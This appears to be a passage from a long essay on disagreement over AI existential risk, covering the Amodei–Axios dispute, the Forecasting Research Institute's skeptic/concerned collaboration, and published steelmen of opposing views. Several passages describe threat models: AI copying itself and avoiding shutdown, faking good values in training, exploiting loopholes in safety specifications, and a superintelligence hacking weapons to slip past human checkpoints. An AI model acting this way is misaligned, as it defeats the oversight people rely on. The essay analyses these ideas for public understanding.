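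The claim about jobs exaggerates Amodei's forecast. A month earlier, he had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is alarming but far from everyone losing their jobs.

Huang's claim that Amodei believes only Anthropic should build AI is a straw man of what Amodei had said in public. Anthropic's usual argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies among the leaders. People who distrust the company may suspect that it wants to be the only one left, and Gavin Baker's secondhand story of 2026 about "the only private company in the world" reflects the same suspicion. Huang could have presented his claim as a suspicion about where Amodei's policies would lead, rather than as Amodei's belief.

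### The Axios report on handing decisions to AI

A report published by the news site Axios in November 2026 prompted a more complicated denial. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told her this would start a slide toward giving up free will. The headline on the page was shorter, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will".

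Amodei answered the same day on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the issue to autocracy, which would be no more acceptable if it made decisions faster. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he added that nobody who had read his work carefully could reasonably think he held the view.

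Axios stood by its report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The article did include Anthropic's statement that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. It also quoted Amodei as saying that people will often "want to stay in charge", even when they make worse decisions than AI would.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his previous remarks on the subject. Mills had collected four of them, and they are different kinds of statement:

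- In February 2026 he told The New York Times that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This is a recommendation, and it supports the claim that he wants AI to make some important decisions.
- That month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracies if their enemies deployed them first. This would give machines the power to kill, but only under a condition, and it says nothing about who governs.
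- In November 2024 he said that AI systems would lead research projects and would be "ordering humans" around. This is a forecast about laboratories.
- In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from humans.

The last remark is the hardest to reconcile with his distinction between governing and doing tasks, because deciding who gets what across a whole economy is a large part of what governments do. Amodei offered the idea as one possibility and didn't recommend it, but it goes well beyond a task like driving a car.

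Together, the remarks support the article's modest claim that Amodei would leave some important decisions to AI, but not the headline's phrase about free will, which came from critics describing where such a policy might end. Both Amodei and Axios could be right, since he denied the phrase and Axios defended the article.

Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, which came out in a lawsuit and gave "utopia ruled by god in a box" as the future the company hoped for. The slide is the article's most memorable evidence but probably its weakest about Amodei, because Mills doesn't say who wrote it or whether he approved it.

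His denial doesn't establish what his employees think, so Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic. They said that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Predicting a handover is very different from endorsing one. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they "don't always think it's good". Someone who expects a handover and dreads it disagrees with Amodei's critics only about their chances of preventing it.

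Amodei then accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without building anything different or taking the hard questions seriously, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had both spoken against handing society over to AI, though neither had named Anthropic. Like Huang's remark about ulterior reasons, Amodei's charge is a guess about motive. His claim about their products is easier to test, since his rivals, like Anthropic, do sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

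None of these executives publicly defends a handover. Altman has called it a "terrible idea", and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. They may still disagree about which decisions to leave to machines. Amodei gave at least a partial list: he thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive, design drugs and write software, wants people to supervise AI that builds more powerful AI, and opposes letting AI govern. Altman's and Wang's quoted statements are too general to show whether they would choose differently.

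## An experiment in which each side summarized the other

Public debaters often misread each other because they have little time and want to win. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried nearly the opposite conditions, paying 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks explaining their views to each other and restating what they heard. By the end, each side could list most of the other's main arguments, but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 100.

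Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). A shorter journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in December 2025. The project is some of the best evidence available on whether misunderstanding causes disagreement about AI risk. It suggests that misunderstanding isn't the main cause, at least among people who make an effort to listen.

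### The tournament and the complaints about it

The project followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

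In this study, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. On a broader question about an AI catastrophe, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%. The experts were also gloomier about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views.

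Some readers thought the participants hadn't really engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" wasn't enough to absorb them. Damien Laird, who took part, wrote that team engagement seemed to fall off over time. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. He also wrote that he had spent so much time on the LessWrong forum that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

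If these complaints explained the result, well-informed people with more time should agree more.

### How the collaboration worked

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

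Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which here meant events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

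The skeptics prepared more than the concerned participants. They had to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no skeptical reading list for the concerned participants. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics hadn't heard the case for concern than of whether concerned participants hadn't heard the case against it.

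The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines, although many people concerned about AI would call that an existential catastrophe.

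### The two sides' lists

In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, then grouped the answers. The first table lists the arguments for a lower risk.

| What the skeptics listed | What the concerned listed for them |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
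| Killing everyone is hard, even if an AI kills many people | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical, with little evidence |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People may be able to stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There isn't enough evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | Not on the list |
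| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Not on the list |

The second gives the case for a higher risk.

| What the concerned listed | What the skeptics listed for them |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go right for people to survive | Not on the list |
| Past rates are a poor guide to transformative technology | Past rates are a poor guide to unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast | Progress has been fast, often faster than people predicted |
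| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Alignment is hard, and nobody knows how to do it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| Not on the list | Powerful technology that people don't understand well is inherently risky |
| Rarely mentioned | Extreme dangers call for great caution, even if they are unlikely |

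The skeptics named five of the six arguments that the concerned gave for their own view, and the concerned named four of the skeptics' six. Neither list includes the claim that the other side is lying, wants attention or has watched too many films.

Some skeptics could even write in their opponents' voice. (Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants aliases, with initials from A to K for skeptics and P to Z for the concerned.) When Blake, a skeptic, put the case for concern, he wrote of his own team, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" against worrying about instrumental convergence.

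### Where the summaries differ

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first item on the concerned group's list, that survival needs many things to go right. The omission matters because that item is the counterpart of the skeptics' own favorite argument. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, explained during the project that skeptics list the events that must happen for humanity to go extinct and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same with the events that must happen for humanity to survive.

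Suppose each list has four independent events, each with a 50% chance. The skeptics' method then gives a 6% chance of extinction, and the concerned group's method gives a 6% chance of survival. Whether one starts by assuming that things go well or badly can therefore matter more than any individual estimate.

But the skeptics may have understood the argument and still left it out. The only survey answer that Rosenberg and colleagues quote for it is Yael's three words, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". If few of the concerned thought it was one of their three best arguments, it is hard to blame the skeptics for omitting it. Similarly, the concerned list doesn't mention 2100 being too soon, but two concerned participants, Quentin and Zoe, praised a closely related point, that integrating AI into the economy takes a long time. The lists reflect how the researchers sorted the answers as well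 as what people understood.

Claire, a skeptic, thought one of the best arguments for concern was that nobody knows what AI will be capable of, so people should plan "for the absolute worst". That is a natural reason to worry for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, but someone who puts it at one in four would be alarmed without any special principle of caution. The skeptics seem to have attributed to their opponents the argument that they themselves found most persuasive.

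The survey question encouraged this because it asked for the best arguments rather than the ones the other side would give. A good answer to it is a steelman, which may not resemble what opponents believe.

A few answers also contain phrases that the concerned would probably have rejected. Flint, a skeptic, summarized their view as a prediction that AI would soon reach "super-sentience", but as the coffee robot example shows, the argument doesn't depend on machines being sentient. During the project, Flint also asked why anyone would assume "relentlessly hostile intent". Xander, on the other side, had a standard answer, that a machine might kill people for their resources rather than out of hatred. Another skeptic, Gus, also used "sentience" but added that one might just call it independent agency, so his difference may have been only in wording.

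Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but didn't ask them during the project whether the other side understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. In their comments, some participants said the other group had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

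### How far the forecasts moved

| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

People persuaded each other even less than this small movement suggests. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out. One of these three had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to expect an AI takeover that fell short of the project's definition of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

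Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth appeared to go up only because of a typo in the first forecast. The skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

It isn't unusual for people in such projects to keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars usually had new data, while the AI participants mostly had each other's arguments, since nobody could run an experiment to find out what happens by 2100.

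Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about which side the result reflected badly on. One argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to trust. Another replied, in effect, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a complicated argument, because skeptics can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Both points are reasonable, but the first would be stronger if superforecasters had a record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about world politics that looked two years ahead or less.

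### A thousand years and a wider range of disasters

The two groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues changed the question. At a participant's suggestion, they asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or making people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. They also asked about later centuries.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
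|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't have to add up.)

Widening the set of outcomes closes much of the gap between the two sides' forecasts. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median was over 160 times the skeptics' median, but for the wider set by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Looking further ahead closes most of the rest. The skeptics' median estimate was about a one-in-13 chance that AI would cause some enormous disaster this century, so they aren't predicting that AI will be safe. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote.

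The skeptics also expect AI to advance. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagree about what happens afterwards. The concerned expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expect this in 2450, and three skeptics answered "never". The skeptics said that the last few percent of tasks might take very long, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems widely. This fits the podcast study's finding that people disagree mostly about forecasts and causes.

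Agreement about the next thousand years shouldn't reassure anyone much, because nobody has shown they can forecast that far ahead. It also leaves a practical disagreement, since someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more.

### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The crux that would do most to narrow their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The shutdown experiments on current models wouldn't settle this, because models would have to show all three abilities outside the laboratory.

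Blake and Yael were the middle skeptic-concerned pair, so half of the other pairs would gain more agreement from this question and half would gain less.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
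| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out how far apart the two will probably be in 2030, we need a single probability for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is one point less than now. (They print 21.48, apparently because they apply a percentage from a different, logarithmic measure of disagreement.) So the best crux that 22 people could find in eight weeks would remove about a twentieth of this pair's disagreement.

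If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael both become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises much more and the gap between them grows to 30 points. Their estimates get closer only if the evaluators find nothing alarming and Yael becomes less worried.

Yael doesn't expect to get closer. If we use Yael's 31.5% probability for the crux, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9, and the whole difference comes from Blake thinking the warning sign is less likely than Yael does. Yael isn't being stubborn, because anyone with consistent beliefs has to expect that new evidence will, on average, leave their estimate where it is. If they expected the evidence to lower it, they should lower it today. For the same reason, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will someday put it above 1%.

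This calculation doesn't depend on whether Blake understands Yael. He could recite all of Yael's arguments perfectly and still think that the evidence that would make him believe them probably won't appear.

People can know exactly why someone believes something and still think them a poor judge of such questions. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group expected to learn most from one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by then, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. "They seem to think very differently to me," Gus explained. The skeptics would respond much more if superforecasters became concerned. One of the five researchers, Paul Christiano, has since become more worried.

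These calculations look more precise than they are. When the concerned spent about ten minutes on what they would think if AI killed people in two incidents, the second larger than the first, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate for the case where the incidents didn't happen. People also predicted their own reactions badly. Most of the concerned said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, and then several lowered their estimates because governments had started paying attention.

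### What a blind test would add

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding theory "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" is the better word, because the researchers judged how well the summaries matched while knowing which side had written each one. They also sorted the answers into groups that made the lists easy to compare. But they publish many of the original answers, so readers can check some of their decisions.

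An ideological Turing test would remove most of that judgment. Each skeptic would write a case for concern as if they believed it, and each concerned participant would write a sincere one. Concerned judges who didn't know who wrote what would then try to pick out the imitations, and skeptical judges would do the same with the case against concern. With 11 sincere answers and 11 imitations, a judge who guessed would get 11 right on average, and 16 or more right less than 3% of the time. If the judges regularly got 16 or more right, the imitations would be failing. Flint's use of "super-sentience" might well give him away, while Blake's irritated paragraph might pass.

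Such a test would also reward knowing what opponents find obvious and what they mention only when pressed, which the survey didn't measure. But passing it wouldn't prove deep understanding, because a good mimic can reproduce a group's vocabulary without seeing why anyone finds its arguments convincing.

The sample is a bigger limitation than the judging. Each side had only eleven people, and the researchers chose them partly because they were pleasant to argue with. The researchers also paid them by the hour and provided moderators to keep them polite. The results suggest that people like these can disagree for reasons other than misunderstanding. But the results are weak evidence about venture capitalists, present-harms critics or people arguing on social media, who may misunderstand each other badly. The researchers surveyed participants only at the end, so we can't tell how much they learned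 from the project and how much they already knew.

Open Philanthropy's role also warrants some suspicion, because it had spent heavily on reducing AI risk. It paid for the study, helped choose the concerned participants and recommended reading for the skeptics. Its influence should have favored the case for concern. Since the skeptics hardly changed their views, that influence doesn't easily explain the main result.

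### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The scores therefore give no general reason to prefer either group's predictions.

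Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks, including one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. Experts had given these results probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, the institute wrote in a post. In 2022, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

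This record on benchmarks counts against the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI. It doesn't test their claim that killing everyone is hard or their doubts about whether AI will have harmful goals.

Most of the collaboration's questions won't have answers until 2030, but AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are already relevant to one of them. In 2023, the median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. Neither group thought the outcome would change their estimate of the danger much. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

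## Written attempts to state the other side's strongest case

A good test of any statement of an opponent's case is whether the opponent would accept it. Most published attempts would pass only partly, if at all. The clearest success is an article that two opposing camps wrote together.

### An article by both sides

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Seven months after its release, three of its writers (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) and their critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025).

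Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies attacks on AI systems, brought them together. At a two-day workshop that July, he, Larsen and Kapoor had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on his conversations with the others. They then rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

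Many of the article's 11 agreements depend on the term "strong AGI", which it defines roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, though the AI 2027 team adds in a footnote that it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful, which partly answers the complaint that nothing could prove them wrong.

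The article records disagreements next to the agreements:

| Subject | Both sides | AI 2027 team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat the best humans on most current tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some of these tests are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't make a job easy to automate, and people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
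| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help manage AI's effects |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight | AI may still be unreliable at these in 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI that improves itself | It would be dangerous if it happened in secret | It could lead to an explosion of rapid gains | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |

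They also agree on a fair amount of policy. Both want independent audits of the most advanced systems and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and both oppose giving current AI autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons or government decisions. Both also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

### What the two sides can no longer say about each other

In this article, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and another that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. Nobody can now fairly say that they think AI is a fad or that alignment is a solved problem.

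It is also wrong to say the AI 2027 team is sure superintelligence will arrive in 2027. In the joint article, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. They considered the scenario plausible but faster than they expected, so the title misled many readers.

However, the wording hides some disagreement. The heading about benchmarks says that most "will likely" saturate soon, meaning that AI will match or beat experts on them, but the text says only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gives it a 20% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance can both agree that it is possible. Similarly, both sides accept "at least as big a deal as the internet" as a minimum, but they mainly disagree about the maximum.

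### Two forecasts that failed early

The article predicts that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". Six months after the article appeared, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI solved ten more long-standing problems that summer. Researchers still chose the problems, but if mathematics counts as science, the forecast has already failed.

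The article also says that AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter has since reported growing evidence that agents can do this on some tasks.

The benchmark forecast looks likely to prove correct, but it would be hard to refute because it is only a claim about what is possible. The predictions that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and that people will still do most jobs then, are still unresolved.

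Both sides made the same two mistakes, each time underestimating AI. A joint statement by opponents is excellent evidence of what they believe, but they can still be wrong about AI.

### Katja Grace's list of gaps

The most thorough attempt by one concerned person is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by Grace, the founder of AI Impacts. She reduces the argument for AI x-risk to three claims: superhuman AI will pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and AI with bad goals will be able to take control. She then lists gaps in each claim and, for nearly every gap, describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so readers can compare her descriptions with what happens.

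Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, who wrote the newsletter Future Matters, later asked her which gaps mattered most to her. She picked the question of how close AI will get to human values. When they raised her comparison with corporations, she called it a compelling argument that the usual case for AI risk is incomplete.

Her argument about values goes roughly like this:

1. People's values differ, and most of us don't think it would be a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future.
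2. An AI's values therefore don't have to match anyone's exactly, only to come about as close as people's values come to each other's.
3. AI learns from huge numbers of examples, and it learns many complicated things accurately that way.
4. So an AI that learns human values from examples may well come close enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. For instance, a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that one could just as well call faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, she says, while programs trained on photographs hardly ever do.

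A good reply is that it matters where the errors are. Let U be how good an outcome really is for people, and U′ the AI's estimate of U. If the two never differ by more than ε, an AI that picks the outcome with the highest U′ gets one at most 2ε worse than the best. Grace is right that such an AI would be fairly safe. But an AI could score a million plans almost perfectly and mistakenly give the top score to one that kills everyone. Its average error could be tiny, and it would still choose that plan.

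Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) explains why an AI might find such mistakes. Suppose people give it a goal and an approximate description of what counts as safe. There is no problem if it can easily meet the goal safely, but otherwise it has a reason to look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do, and may satisfy the letter of the description but not its spirit.

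Grace answers that the danger comes from systems that search hard for the best plan, and she doubts that most AI will do that. A household robot built from habits such as "if in the hallway, move north" could tidy the house without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. She thinks buyers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. The reply is therefore much stronger for AI that searches hard than for AI that mostly follows habits. She also admits that an AI could learn to fake good values during training, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

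### Why corporations haven't destroyed the world

Grace's other main argument replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the case for AI risk. Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want, and one that pursues only revenue will harm people when that increases revenue. Corporations can also do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to take control of the future from humanity. They do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so the case for AI risk must be missing something.

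The usual reply is that AI may not have the same limits as corporations. Corporations consist of people, who quit, leak documents and want different things, and they can't make a million copies of their best engineer, so they have no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined.

That is probably true, but making this reply means conceding Grace's point, because none of it appears in the three claims. Anyone who relies on it has to add and defend a premise about how much more powerful AI will become. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that almost every part of the argument needs to be more quantitative. AI Impacts later made a similar objection to the argument that AI could empower people whose values others find catastrophic, saying that this argument applies to anything that gives people power.

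### Whose arguments are these?

Grace calls her list "a bunch of arguments that occur to me" and doesn't attribute the arguments to anyone, but some skeptics would recognize their own views in parts of it. She writes that AI's power will depend on what people allow it to do, that people with good AI tools may nearly match an independent AI, and that some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor made similar arguments three years later.

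Some concerned readers also took the list seriously. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers all three claims likely, and goes through each counterargument because giving up any of the claims would change its overall view.

Grace concluded that AI risk is "a reasonable concern" but that she couldn't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely. She put the probability of doom at about 7%. A skeptic who puts it at 0.1% might accept many of her arguments and still think she gave them too little weight.

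### Bengio's thirteen kinds of objector

Yoshua Bengio's review sorts objections by who holds them, in 13 sections with headings such as "For those who think that international treaties will not work". Each section states a view and explains why it didn't persuade him.

Some of the people he describes would probably accept his description. He takes seriously those who fear China will win the AI race. He says he shares their belief in democracy and calls the situation a "tragic dilemma".

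Accelerationists have more reason to complain about how Bengio presents their case. He says their core argument is that slowing down would give up extraordinary economic and social growth. He agrees that this may well be true, and suggests finding the cure for cancer "a bit later". Marc Andreessen's main objection to slowing down is that people will die in the meantime, and Bengio doesn't address it in those terms. Bengio also says many of these arguments come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with a financial interest in speed.

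In another section, Bengio answers the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones because good people outnumber bad ones. He replies that an attacker may have the advantage, for instance by secretly developing a biological weapon and releasing it all at once. But Yann LeCun gave a different reason in 2019 for expecting the good AIs to win, arguing that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat a more general one. Bengio's point about attackers is relevant to LeCun's argument but doesn't address the claim about specialization.

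His overall label for these, "no worry" arguments, would also annoy many skeptics, because someone who puts the risk at 0.38%, or who wants hospitals to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, isn't saying there is nothing to worry about. He also says that many of the arguments are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning.

In Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary person who sees no reason to worry asks the questions. This format makes a writer put objections in an opponent's voice, but an imaginary opponent can't tell the writer that an objection is misstated. A reply to a real person is easier to check. For example, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases 22 criticisms by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski before answering them, and anyone can compare the paraphrases with his talk.

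### The feeling that it is ridiculous

Eleven of Cegłowski's 22 criticisms were what MIRI called outside-view arguments, which judge an idea by things like how it looks from a distance and who believes it. The LessWrong post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to turn this sort of reaction into proper reasoning. Its writer, who is worried about AI, imagines a skeptic called Bob listening to a worried person called Alice. Bob has several reasons for doubt:

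- What people produce and consume has grown for about 12,000 years, and extinction would break the trend.
- Clever theories often fail in ways nobody expected.
- Alice gains status or donations if Bob believes her.
- People mostly discuss AI risk online, where bad news does well.
- The idea appears in science fiction.

The last reason is better than it sounds. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, 100 of them good, and science fiction has used a tenth of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. Bob hears every good idea from experts and every science-fiction idea from films. He therefore knows 90 good ideas that aren't in science fiction, and 10 good and 90 bad ones that are. Nine tenths of the science-fiction ideas he knows are bad, and none of the others are. So it is reasonable for him to be suspicious of science-fiction ideas, even though they are no worse than average. This reasoning is weaker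 for AI risk, because Bob would probably have heard about it from Turing Award winners even if nobody had made *The Terminator*.

The writer calls the whole argument extremely strong but still finds the case for AI risk stronger, or at least as strong. In the comments, the writer estimates that Yudkowsky's theory alone implies a risk of about 99%, and that allowing for the ways theories fail lowers it to about 60%.

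Readers pointed out that the curve in the post predicts an impossible amount of production in 2047, so it is poor evidence that life will go on as usual. Others said that gut reactions are useful for deciding whether to look into an idea, but should count for much less once someone has studied the arguments. One reader said that friends who doubt AI risk have heard many predictions of doom that didn't come true, which is close to Bob's reasoning. According to this reader, they also think AI may do harm somewhere but will never affect them personally, which the post doesn't mention.

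The post wrongly says that people reach very low estimates only through gut feelings. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, whose median estimate was about 0.1%, gave reasons such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

### Popular arguments as numbered premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six co-authors write that skeptics have made their case in newspapers, interviews and blogs, but that hardly anyone has developed it in academic journals. They therefore restate three popular arguments as premises and conclusions. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

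They call one of these arguments "Checkpoints for Intervention". It draws on several people, including Steven Pinker, who wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Slightly shortened, it says:

1. Before a superintelligent AI can threaten humanity, developments must pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the point at which people could still shut it down.
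3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions at these checkpoints.

The paper finds the argument unconvincing. Once a superintelligence exists, it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers, so the later checkpoints may not stop it. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize that a system was dangerous and all agree not to build it, and no leading AI company joined the pause in 2023.

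The criticism of the later checkpoints relies on Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. A skeptic could object that this assumes part of what is in dispute, that anyone could build something that capable.
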